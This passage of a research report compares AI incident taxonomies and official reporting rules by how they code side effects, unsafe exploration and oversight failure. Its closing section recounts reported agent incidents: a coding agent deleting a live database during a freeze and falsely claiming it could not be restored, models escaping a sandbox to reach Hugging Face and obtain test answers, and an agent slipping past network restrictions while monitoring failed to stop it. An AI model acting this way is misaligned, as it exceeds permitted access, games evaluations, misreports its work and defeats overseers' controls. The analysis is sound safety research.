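Still, an analyst could read all 22 records in a day or two, though few laboratory accidents reach the archive. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident Overview*, which covers a larger set of AIID incidents, also puts the pre-deployment share at 2%.

### Where the three problems would go

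The domain taxonomy has seven domains, which the AIID's page divides into 23 subdomains. None of the three problems has its own subdomain.

Side effects could go under 7.1, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". The definition covers systems that "act in conflict with ethical standards" or with what people want, especially their designers or users. A cleaning robot that breaks a vase fits this definition, because its designer wanted the vase intact, but it doesn't fit the category's name, because the robot is pursuing the goal its designer gave it. The definition mentions reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matched its designers' wishes only in training, but neither example resolves whether the broken vase belongs in 7.1.

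The alternative is 7.3, "Lack of capability or robustness", for systems that "fail to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions". In Arnold and Toner's power company scenario, the software wore out the turbines and brought down the grid. Many people would call that software unreliable, even though it earned money as its owners had asked.

Exploration accidents have no code of their own. They would probably also be coded under 7.3, but its phrase "under varying conditions" has the same drawback as CSETv0's definition of robustness.

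Code 5.2, "Loss of human agency and autonomy", is an imperfect fit for oversight failure. It covers people who delegate key decisions to AI systems, and AI systems whose decisions "diminish human control and autonomy". But the consequences it lists, such as feeling disempowered or losing the ability to shape a fulfilling life, mostly concern people who live under an AI's decisions, not a supervisor who misses an error. Code 5.1, "Overreliance and unsafe use", fits the supervisor better. It would also fit the New York dispatchers who trusted their software too much. Neither code fits the caretaker whose stop button did not work, who did not rely on the robot at all.

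| Problem | Result of the test | Nearest MIT codes |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Absorbed, but by either of two codes | 7.1, 7.3 |
| Unsafe exploration | No code | 7.3, "Pre-deployment" |
| Oversight failure | Partly absorbed | 5.1, 5.2, and 7.4 (lack of transparency) if the system was opaque |

The domain list also mixes causes with harms, and an incident gets only one subdomain. The mistranslated Arabic greeting could be coded as 1.3 (unequal performance across groups), 3.1 (false or misleading information) or 7.3. Whichever code it gets, a reader who filters for either of the other two will miss it.

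### At most eight incidents under 7.1

The largest subdomain is 7.3, with 253 incidents, or about a quarter of those coded. The AIID's page shows only the five most common subdomains, and 7.1 is not one of them. But domain 7 has 261 incidents in total, which leaves 8 for its other four subdomains. If each incident's domain and subdomain agree, 7.1 has at most 8 incidents, or 0.8% of the total. Domains 5 and 6 have 40 incidents between them, so by the same reasoning 5.1 and 5.2 together have at most 40.

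The figure for 7.1 is surprisingly low compared with the 2021 results. CSETv0's "Specification" code is similar in meaning to 7.1, and CSET's annotators gave it to 45 of about 100 incidents. MIT's 988 incidents presumably include most of those. If they include all 45, at least 37 now have a code other than 7.1.

The figures differ even though the incidents are the same, partly because MIT's list has separate subdomains for discrimination, privacy and false information, so a biased system no longer has to count as a specification failure. The name of subdomain 7.1 also contributes, because it suggests an AI with its own goals. A reader who saw only one figure might conclude that AI systems act against their designers' wishes in nearly half of all incidents (the older figure) or almost never (the newer one).

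The AIID's list has no subdomain for harm from interactions between AI systems. MIT's tracker uses 24 subdomains, one more than the AIID, so a newer edition may have added this one. Until the AIID adopts the longer list, readers can't find such incidents by filtering its records by code.

### A classifier that reads every report

Claude Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, coded the 988 incidents. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the tool that sends it the reports on each incident. In the first of two requests, the model summarises the incident, lists the harms and chooses the MIT codes. In the second, it rates how severe each harm was. It receives only the structured list of harms for this step, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings. The tool also stores a short justification for every choice and a confidence rating for the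 analysis.

The results appear in MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, covers 1,600 incidents. That is nearly the whole archive, so the tracker largely avoids the coverage problem that limited both CSETv1 and GMF.

Automatic coding also avoids the false trends that appear when a code set changes. If MIT added a code for unsafe exploration, it could rerun the classifier on every old incident instead of applying the new code only to later ones. Mylius says he built the tool mainly for this reason and because the volume of reports is growing.

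But the model has to choose from the list in its instructions. It might process an article that clearly describes a robot trying out new movements, include that in its summary, and still have to code the accident as 7.3. The stored summaries and justifications could therefore be more informative than the codes. An analyst could search them for words such as "trial" or "experiment", which involves the same guesswork as searching CSETv0's free text but covers the whole archive.

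The tracker assigns each incident only one subdomain, so its trends also need careful interpretation. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident Timeline*, the share of incidents attributed to lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share for fraud and scams rose every year. The shares add up to 100%, so a large increase in deepfake scams would lower the robustness share even if the number of robot and car failures stayed the same.

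### Ten incidents for a validation

Mylius's early spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a harm severity rating one or two points away from a human's. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more careful pilot. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on 10 incidents, coded them separately, then agreed on a final answer for each. The researchers compared these answers with the choices of eight language models.

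On the causal taxonomy, every model matched the agreed answers more often than the two reviewers had matched each other. On subdomains, some models fell below the reviewers' rate by about one incident in ten, a gap the researchers consider too small to be meaningful. The reviewers' own agreement was low on harm severity, with a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near agreement, of 0.31.

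Ten incidents are too few to establish much, because even a model that got all ten right could have a true error rate as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. The researchers took one incident from each of the seven domains and a second from each of the three most common, so only two came from domain 7. Since 97% of the AIID's incidents in that domain are coded 7.3, both may well have been 7.3. In that case, the pilot did not test whether a model can recognise an incident that belongs under 7.1, and the low count for 7.1 could be due to the classifier missing such incidents.

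The reviewers also used the same categories and instructions as the models. If an accident involved exploration, a reviewer and a model could both choose 7.3 and score a perfect match.

MIT's pages differ on how far the classifier has been validated. On the tracker's incident view, the MIT AI Risk Initiative says the classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and promises an article. On the tracker's main page, it says nobody has yet completed a systematic validation study. The pilot could support both statements, but only the second conveys how small it was.

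The researchers plan to recode the whole archive with a better model and revised instructions. They tested each model's consistency by running it three times on the same incident, and the rate of identical answers ranged from 94% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Changing the classifier changes every value of *M* in the counting model, so readers will need to know which classifier produced each count. The researchers also suggest scoring how relevant each category is instead of forcing a single choice. This would help with the Uber crash, where both the software and the driver failed, but it would not add categories missing from the list.

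### New failure codes for generative AI

Some researchers wrote new codes and applied them by hand. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* took its 499 incidents from the AIID and the AIAAIC repository. Two researchers practised together on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently, and settled every disagreement by discussion. They could record any number of failure modes per incident.

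One list of 14 failure modes, in four groups, builds on an earlier list of engineering failures. It adds codes for problems of use, which the earlier list left out.

| Group | Incidents | Failure modes in the group closest to the three problems |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | None |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Failure of safety guardrails (13) |
| Release | 9 | None |
| Use | 301 | Improper use (23) |

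The groups add up to more than 499 because some incidents have several failure modes. The most common single mode, malicious use, accounts for 198 incidents. An analyst using the older list of engineering failures could have recorded many of these only by misclassifying them.

Two of the new codes resemble oversight failure. "Improper use" applies when people give a generative AI system work that requires professional training or has to meet industry standards, and then fail to review the output properly. The main example is lawyers who filed court documents citing cases that a chatbot invented. The researchers coded these incidents as both "Hallucination" and "Improper use", because the harm required both a false output and a lawyer who didn't check it. A field that allowed only one code would have left out one of these causes. "Failure of safety guardrails" covers safety features that fail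 or cause new problems, which includes some cases where a supervising tool does not work. Together, the two codes apply to at most 36 incidents, or 7%.

These figures show that public reports can support a code for at least one kind of oversight failure. Court cases are unusually good sources, though, because judges often state in their rulings who failed to check what. An oversight failure by a test car's safety driver would need a different code.

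Neither side effects nor unsafe exploration has a code on the published list. Most of the incidents harmed people who were not using the system, but this is not clear evidence of side effects, because many of these people were the intended victims of scams and fake pornography. The researchers recorded the problem that contributed most directly to each harm, so a fault in a training objective could go unrecorded if a user's mistake came later.

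The published list also leaves out any failure mode that was in the researchers' full codebook but that they never applied. This makes the chart easier to follow for most readers. But it removes the information most useful to someone looking for a rare problem, which is whether the code for it was never applied or never existed. She would have to open the codebook to find out.

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) coded 202 privacy and ethics incidents from AIAAIC and included a field for the source of the disclosure. The researchers think that problems in design and testing are underreported, since companies have little reason, and often no duty, to publish what they find. The disclosure field could help explain a low count of these problems. If nearly all disclosures come from victims and journalists, accidents inside a company's laboratory will be missing from the data no matter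 which codes are available.

### Codes for the response to an incident

In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) set out to classify failures and their remedies, but they added new codes only for remedies. They gathered 9,705 news articles from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. They used the language model GPT-5-mini to extract the actions people had taken in response to each incident, and found at least one action in 6,893 articles. They then compared these actions with an MIT list of 23 kinds of risk mitigation, which other researchers had compiled from published frameworks.

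Many actions did not fit the existing list, so Popchanovska and colleagues added nine subcategories, including withdrawing a system, going to court, paying compensation and denying responsibility. When they labelled the articles with the longer list, 9,629 of the 23,994 labels (40%) came from the new subcategories. They describe this as a 67% expansion, which is the number of labels from the new subcategories divided by the number from the old ones.

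This is a rare measurement of how much a list drawn from the literature can miss. The published frameworks had no category for a company that denies everything, although real companies do. A list of causes would not necessarily miss 40% too, because news articles usually report what a company did after an accident and much less often why the accident happened. The counts are of articles, so an incident that many newspapers covered may count many times. Popchanovska and colleagues checked 300 labelled articles by hand and found that different instructions to the model changed each category's share by only 1 to 3%.

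None of the nine subcategories resembles the three problems, since a record that a company withdrew its robot does not show why the robot hurt someone. But one of them, "Incident Investigation", marks articles that mention a technical or internal inquiry into what went wrong. These incidents are the most likely to have sources that state a cause, so an analyst could start with them when looking for exploration accidents or missed alarms.

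### Harm codes for the general public

AIAAIC went in the same direction as CSETv1. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) sorts harm into nine types and 69 subcategories. More than 25 volunteers developed the taxonomy and tested it on 39 incidents. By design, the taxonomy has no code for any of the three problems.

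Their reason differs from CSET's. They wanted a list that the public could understand and that would not depend on any particular technology. Someone who lost her job because of an algorithm can say what happened to her, but she can't be expected to know whether its objective was faulty. Abercrombie and colleagues call their approach "outside-in" because they collected reported events first and shaped the categories to fit. An "inside-out" list would start with known vulnerabilities and apply them to events as they arrive. The outside-in approach keeps a list close to what people have suffered, but a harm nobody has reported is unlikely to get a category.

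### The AIID's policy on new taxonomies

When CSETv0 appeared in 2021, McGregor invited readers to write their own taxonomies as one way to correct for biases in which incidents people report. Under the AI Incident Database's stricter taxonomy policy of 30 May 2025, a new taxonomy's categories "should map meaningfully to existing AIID incidents or hazards". The policy also gives preference to taxonomies that have already been applied to the relevant incidents, and to organisations that will keep applying them.

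There are good reasons to require that categories match real records. CSET stopped annotating in 2024, and GMF covers only a small part of the archive. If the database accepted every proposed taxonomy, readers would soon have dozens of filters that return almost nothing. The requirement also keeps out speculation, and an editor can check whether a category meets it.

But the policy makes it harder to propose a code for a problem that isn't yet visible in the archive. A researcher who wants to add "Unsafe exploration", for example, has to point to existing cases. Any such cases are hard to find without that code, because past annotators have filed them under "Robustness", "Generalization Failure" or 7.3, and the reports on others may not mention that the system was learning.

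The word "hazards" helps with part of this. The policy doesn't define it, but a hazard is usually a danger that has not yet caused harm. The researcher could cite a report about a warehouse robot that tried risky movements near workers without hitting anyone, if the archive held one. But the policy refers to hazards already in the AIID, so a danger known only from laboratory experiments or theory would not obviously count.

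The AIID may apply the rule less strictly than its wording suggests. The MIT taxonomy is still on the database's list of applied taxonomies, although four of its subdomains have at most eight incidents between them and one of the four concerns the welfare of AI systems. This is weak evidence, because the AIID was already showing the MIT codes in April 2025, several weeks before the policy's date. To be included on the public list, a taxonomy only has to be "of sufficient quality and completeness".

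Under another of the policy's principles, categories should describe incidents without blaming the people or companies involved. This could affect codes for oversight failure. A code called "Negligent supervisor" would clearly break the rule, but "Alarm sounded, operator did not respond" should be acceptable because it records an event without assigning fault.

Automatic classification has made it much easier to satisfy the preference for taxonomies already in use. In 2021, applying a new code took a group of students months. Now the researcher could write a definition of unsafe exploration, have a language model apply it to the reports on all 1,600 incidents, and check a sample of the answers by hand. If she found cases, she would also meet the policy's first requirement. If she found none, she would have a count of zero for a defined code across a known number of incidents, which no earlier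 code set could provide. She would still not meet the first requirement as written, though, because the category would have no incidents to map to.

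## 2024 to 2026: what official reporting rules ask for

The databases depend mostly on news reports, so their annotators often can't tell why a system failed. The developer usually has a better chance of finding out, and governments have begun to require developers to report some incidents. In these schemes, the legal definition of an incident is the admission rule, and the reporting form is the code set. Either one may leave out a safety problem.

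### Incidents and hazards in the OECD's definitions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy countries. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, which includes near misses.

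The definitions are broad enough to cover all three safety problems, though they name none of them. They include development, so a robot that injures a technician while it is still learning causes an incident, and a near miss is a hazard. They also list use separately from malfunction, so a cleaning robot that breaks a vase while working exactly as designed causes an incident too.

### Seven mandatory criteria out of 29

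*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) turned these definitions into a form with 29 criteria, which countries can adopt or adapt. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, information about the person reporting, supporting material, severity, type of harm, and how the AI system relates to the incident. The last is the main field for causes.

| Criterion | Permitted answers | Mandatory |
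|---|---|---|
| How the AI system is related to the incident | Direct cause; contributing factor; system did not act when it should have; human error; overreliance and intentional misuse (a single answer); breach of the law; other | Yes |
| Unintended or wrongful use | Tick box and short text | No |
| Link to the training data | Tick box and short text | No |
| Link to the AI model | Tick box and short text | No |
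| Link to the interaction of several AI systems | Tick box and short text | No |
| Maximum autonomy level | Four levels, from supporting a human to acting with no human in the loop; other | No |

Oversight failure fits two answers in the first row. Perset and colleagues describe overreliance as depending too much on a system and "disregarding proper oversight", and they count an operator's inadequate monitoring as human error. Someone reporting the case of the New York dispatchers who trusted their software too much could choose either answer, or both.

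However, counting these answers would not give the number of oversight failures. "Overreliance and intentional misuse" covers both a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis and somebody who uses facial recognition to spy on people. The form has space to explain each answer, and a reader could separate the two cases only by reading those explanations. The caretaker whose stop button did not work fits neither answer, because she was watching the robot and did the right thing. As in the CSET taxonomies, the autonomy level records a supervisor's position but not how well she did her job.

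Side effects fall under "human error", which includes developer mistakes that lead to unintended outcomes even though the system works as intended. An objective that leaves out the vase is one such mistake. "Direct cause" fits less well because Perset and colleagues reserve it for malfunctions and erroneous outputs.

Unsafe exploration has no code. A reporter could choose "Other" and explain that the robot was trying out a new movement, which is more than CSETv0 allowed. But nothing on the form would prompt her to mention that the robot was still learning.

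Perset and colleagues initially had a criterion close to this one. They began with 88 criteria from four sources, including the AIID and an OECD portal for product recalls, and one group of criteria covered a model's capacity to evolve before or after deployment. The final list has no such criterion, although it includes one for the model's licence.

Ten of the 29 criteria are on the list because at least three of the four sources already used them. This makes records from different sources easier to compare, but it favours questions that earlier designers thought of. Perset and colleagues chose the other 19 for the detail they provide, and a question found only in the AIID could be included only as one of these.

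Keeping the form general lets anybody fill it in, including people harmed by a system they know nothing about. Perset and colleagues suggest that authorities could write further guidelines to collect information about causes from people with privileged access, and make more of the criteria mandatory.

### The EU's definition of a serious incident

The European Union's AI Act makes some reports compulsory. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or to control access to essential services. They must report serious incidents to national authorities. Under the Act, an AI system's incident or malfunction counts as serious if it causes one of four outcomes, even indirectly:

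- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

All four are harms, so the definition has no code for any of the three problems. It also excludes near misses, which the OECD would record as hazards.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how to apply the definition. It describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance, and a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or as the provider's technical documentation states. Side effects are hard to classify under these descriptions. A cleaning robot that breaks a vase has pursued its objective as planned, but the breakage could count as "unexpected system behaviour", which the draft includes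 in its examples of incidents and malfunctions.

European medical device law avoids this difficulty by including "any undesirable side-effect" and user errors caused by a device's ergonomic features in its definition of an incident. The Commission quotes that definition in a footnote but says that definitions from other sectors do not apply to the AI Act.

A side effect must also do enough damage to count. Under the draft, harm to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its purpose, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. A smashed vase would meet both conditions, though the Commission also wants providers to consider the scale and monetary value of the harm. Grass torn up by delivery robots would probably not qualify. Dozens of broken turbines might. If the damage irreversibly disrupted the power supply, the provider of a high-risk system would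 have to report it within two days. The deadline is 10 days for a death and 15 for most other serious incidents.

The draft gives conflicting guidance on oversight failures. It covers incidents that an AI system causes indirectly, such as when a wrong analysis of a medical image leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. But it excludes incidents due to "unexpected errors by the system-users". If a self-driving car hits a cyclist while its safety driver is watching a film, the provider could call the driver's inattention an unexpected error. A regulator could reply that it was reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the draft covers. The provider first decides whether to report, and it has an interest in the narrower reading.

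*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft for assuming that one system causes each incident. Its example is pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other and drove up prices without explicit coordination. The OECD's form has an optional field for such interactions.

### Investigation after the report

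The definition leaves out causes, but Article 73 requires the provider to look for them. The provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Examples in the Commission's draft include overwriting training data and modifying log files. An investigator would need these records to find out whether a robot was exploring when it injured someone.

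The Commission published a draft reporting template along with the guidance. The template has five sections, beginning with administrative information and data about the system, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026, when Article 73 was originally due to take effect.

An amending law called the AI Omnibus has since postponed most of the EU's rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* specifies that the new dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so its date may not have changed. But the postponed sections include the rules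 that decide which systems are high-risk, and until those apply, providers may have little to report under Article 73.

### Root causes in the Code of Practice

A separate duty covers providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the AI Act calls models with systemic risk. As act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, Article 55 requires these providers to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models and has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

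A company can show that it complies by signing the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Under Commitment 9, a report should include the chain of events and a root cause analysis covering the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* dates the matching template to 4 November 2025.

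This is the strongest request for causes in any of the official schemes. A company that knows its model caused harm while trying an action to learn from the result should say so in the root cause analysis. It should also report any monitoring tool that failed, so the item on safeguards covers some oversight failures. But the analysis is free text and the template has no code for exploration, so an official would have to read and code the reports before anyone could count exploration accidents.

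The Commission also lists loss of control among the risks that these providers must address. The list is for assessing risks in advance, so a loss of control is not automatically a reportable incident. The provider still has to decide whether it was serious enough.

In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that OpenAI's agents caused a serious incident in the legal sense when they took over a German website, since nobody died and critical infrastructure kept running. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) think the incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face is reportable, but warn that future incidents may not be.

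The Code gives near misses a role that the Act does not. Hennis points out that near misses can lead a company to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model, and that companies should consider them when identifying risks. A signatory might therefore keep useful internal records of cases where a supervisor stepped in just in time, even though it need not report each one.

### Loss of control in California and New York

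California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train the largest AI models, which it calls frontier models. These companies must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law defines four kinds of incident, two of which concern control of the model.

The first is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". This comes closer to naming oversight failure than anything in the EU's definition, but the injury requirement excludes most cases. If an AI agent ignores its operator's stop command for an hour and deletes a company's files, the operator has clearly lost control, but the incident doesn't qualify because nobody is hurt. SB 53 also doesn't define loss of control, so it's unclear whether the term covers cases where a supervisor could have stopped the system but didn't notice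 that she should.

In the other kind, a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer "to subvert the controls or monitoring". Nobody has to be injured, but the behaviour must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, which the law defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count. An agent that gets past its controls through an ordinary software flaw, without deceiving anyone, would not fit this category.

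The remaining two kinds are theft or alteration of model weights that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. Side effects and exploration accidents could qualify if they killed enough people, but neither has its own code. The report needs to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. The last item would help somewhat in finding exploration accidents, because much of a model's learning happens before release.

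New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature originally passed it in 2025, had a broader category, "the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls". Even without an injury, a failure qualified if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A stop button that failed on a powerful model could have met that test.

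Amendments in 2026 largely replaced New York's definitions with California's, including the injury requirement for loss of control. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. The change spares companies from applying two definitions to the same event, but it removes the only category in these laws written for failed controls in general.

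### The schemes compared

This table applies the same test to the official schemes as to the databases, with "absent" for a problem that has no code.

| Scheme | Side effects | Unsafe exploration | Oversight failure | Harm required | Who reports | Reports public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Absorbed | Absent | Partly absorbed | No, includes hazards | Anyone | Depends on who adopts it |
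| EU, Article 73 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Yes | Providers of high-risk systems | No |
| EU, Code of Practice | Absent | Absent | Partly absorbed | Yes, but companies also track near misses | Providers of models with systemic risk | No |
| California, SB 53 | Absent | Absent | Partly absorbed | Yes, except for deception | Frontier developers; the public may also report | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
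| New York, RAISE | Absent | Absent | Partly absorbed | Yes, except for deception | Frontier developers | Annual report by a state office |

### Confidential causes and public counts

A developer can often answer questions that an outside annotator can't. Suppose a warehouse robot swings its arm into a worker. A journalist can report the injury and perhaps quote a colleague who saw it. The developer can check the logs to see whether the software chose that movement because it rated the movement best or because it had seldom tried it. The developer also has the objective, the training data and the record of any alarm that a supervisor received.

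The answer may still be wrong, since a company that fears a lawsuit may prefer to blame the operator. To reduce that fear, the Code states that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the AI Office requested more information from both companies about incidents in the summer because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

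Even an accurate report may not change the public figures. Suppose developers send regulators 30 confidential reports in a year, and 6 of them describe exploration accidents. If none of the 6 reaches the press, the AIID's editors have nothing to add, and its count stays the same. In the counting model, the regulator's files have their own values of *a* and *M*, and improving those doesn't change the AIID's values. Publishing the total of 30 would not help much, because readers couldn't tell how many of the accidents involved exploration. If the published summary were anonymous, they also couldn't tell which incidents the AIID already had, so adding the two totals could count some events twice.

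Confidentiality is useful because companies may disclose more if competitors can't read their reports, and because some reports describe security flaws that others could exploit. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats the anonymity of reporters and what happens after a report as separate design choices. A regulator could therefore keep the reports confidential and still publish how many incidents had each cause, if someone had coded the causes.

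No regulator appears to have published a total yet. California's first annual summary is not due until January 2027, when New York's law also takes effect. In the EU, the public learns about individual reports largely from the Commission's answers to journalists, which can be hard to interpret. The Spanish news agency EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* reported on 7 September 2026 that the Commission had confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI, after news broke of the German website. A spokesman declined to say when it had arrived. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack but not the website. Both accounts could be accurate if the confirmed report was about Hugging Face. But Hennis took it to be about the website, and a reader who did the same would count two reports where there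 may have been only one.

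## 2026: recent agent incidents put through each code set

Official reports are mostly confidential, so public counts of AI incidents still depend on which events the AIID's editors accept and what they write about them. Atherton and McGregor revised the editors' guide on 1 October 2026, partly to cover AI agents, systems that use software tools or permissions to carry out tasks in several steps.

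The guide's four core fields record the developer, deployer, harmed party and implicated system, but not the cause. Atherton and McGregor describe misuse, failure and security as "lenses" for thinking about an incident, but these are not types of record, and one incident can fit several. The failure lens covers any system that does something harmful that goes against its task or reasonable expectations, so a side effect, an exploration accident and a broken stop button could all fit it.

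Editors have to compare causes when they decide whether an event is a variant of an earlier one, because a variant involves the same system, similar harms and "substantially similar causative factors". But they can record the cause only in an optional note, since there is no field for it.

The guide's vocabulary now includes the label "AI agent systems", for systems that have taken consequential steps through tools or delegated authority. The label describes the kind of system, not what went wrong. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* page lists a mix of such incidents. In one, suspected hackers reportedly used agents to break into Taiwanese government systems. In another, an agent reportedly exploited a gym's booking system and removed another member from the waiting list. Someone studying side effects would want only the gym incident, but the label doesn't separate the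 two.

Editors also don't have to research the systems field when they change another part of an older record. Older incidents may therefore lack the label, and a count by year could make it look as if agents began causing harm later than they did.

### Which events get a record

Editors give an event an incident ID only if it is specific, involves an identifiable AI system and has adequate evidence. The system must also have played a real part, which editors judge by considering whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The event must have caused, or nearly caused, harm beyond ordinary inconvenience.

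Near harm means the system started a chain of events that could easily have hurt someone, and something outside the system prevented the harm. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, that is usually not near harm, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed.

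This sensibly keeps thousands of routine shutdowns out of the archive, but it limits what readers can learn from the archive about oversight. If an automatic shutdown worked 990 times out of 1,000 and each of the 10 failures injured somebody, the archive would contain at most those 10 failures. It would look the same if the shutdown had failed 10 times out of 20.

The rule is also unclear about human supervisors. The worker who cuts the power happens to be nearby, but a safety driver's job is to watch the car. Atherton and McGregor's definition of an AI system can include its human operators. If the driver is part of the system, an editor could treat her braking in time as a safeguard that worked and create no record; otherwise, the event is near harm.

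AIID editors leave out errors that stay inside testing and have no consequential use, unless a source documents a concrete event with harm or near harm. An event during a test can still qualify, as in Incident 1803, in which an OpenAI research agent reportedly compromised one of the company's own chip-design servers during an evaluation. The AIID lists OpenAI as the harmed party.

### Four events

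The oldest of the four events compared here is the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, an oversight failure in which the safety driver was watching a show. Beene and Levin describe more than 400 pages of investigators' documents that show lapses in safety and design.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It did this during a "code and action freeze", which was meant to prevent any change to live systems. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* page adds that the agent's output wrongly stated that the data could not be restored, which delayed recovery.

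Whether this was a side effect depends on what counts as the agent's objective. Lemkin had repeatedly told it not to make changes, which covered the database. If those instructions were part of the objective, the agent failed to follow it, which is a different problem. But if its training rewarded finished code and gave no weight to a user's data, the damage to the database was a side effect, like the vase the cleaning robot broke. The reports don't describe the training. The oversight failure is clearer, because the freeze did not stop the agent and the false statement made the damage harder to undo.

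In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* page reports that the models escaped the sandbox, reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and accessed solutions to the test. Axios' *Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark* (2026) reports that an agent also reached infrastructure tied to the project behind the benchmark. Axios takes this as a sign that the agent was still pursuing its assigned task after it escaped.

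The damage to Hugging Face could be called a side effect, since the company had no part in the task. The intrusion was also reward hacking if the models broke in to get the answers, and one event can be both. It fits unsafe exploration less well because OpenAI was evaluating the models, not training them.

Oversight also failed, as OpenAI did not detect the attack for days. Hugging Face found the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring and later reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). There had been earlier signs. OpenAI's technical report describes how agents used an internal software service to communicate in unexpected ways in May, then compromised the same service in early July, causing an outage.

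The last event took place on 20 September 2026, while OpenAI was training a model. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes it based on OpenAI's report. The agent had to identify a person from biographical clues, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot through that gap. It sent a test question about the capital of France, received the right answer, and then sent 18 more questions.

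OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, but the training run continued when it was expected to stop automatically. Staff were unsure whether it should have stopped, and someone halted it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. This is a partial oversight failure, because the monitoring did detect the problem.

The training run is also the closest of the four to unsafe exploration. OpenAI states that its reward signal "already correctly penalised this behaviour". If so, the objective was sound in this respect, and by Leike and colleagues' criterion the problem is one of robustness, the category in which they placed exploration. A penalty also can't prevent a system's first attempt at an action, because the system learns from the penalty only after trying it. The question about France served only to test whether the route worked.

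But the agent was looking for an answer to its task, and a fully trained model might have done the same. OpenAI's account doesn't show that the agent tried the route to learn from the result. The event may be a case of unsafe exploration, but it wasn't an accident because it caused no obvious harm.

### The codes for each event

The table applies the code sets to the four events. "Published" marks codes that the AIID displays on the incident's page. The other codes are inferred from the definitions and the reported facts, and another annotator might choose differently. The table treats the laws as if they had been in force at the time, and the Article 73 row shows only whether the harm was serious enough.

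| Code set | Uber crash, 2018 | Replit deletion, 2025 | Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 | Training run, 20 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID record | Incident 4 | Incident 1152 | Incident 1604 | Apparently none |
| CSETv0, cause | Robustness, Assurance | Specification, Assurance | Specification, Assurance | Specification if read literally, Assurance |
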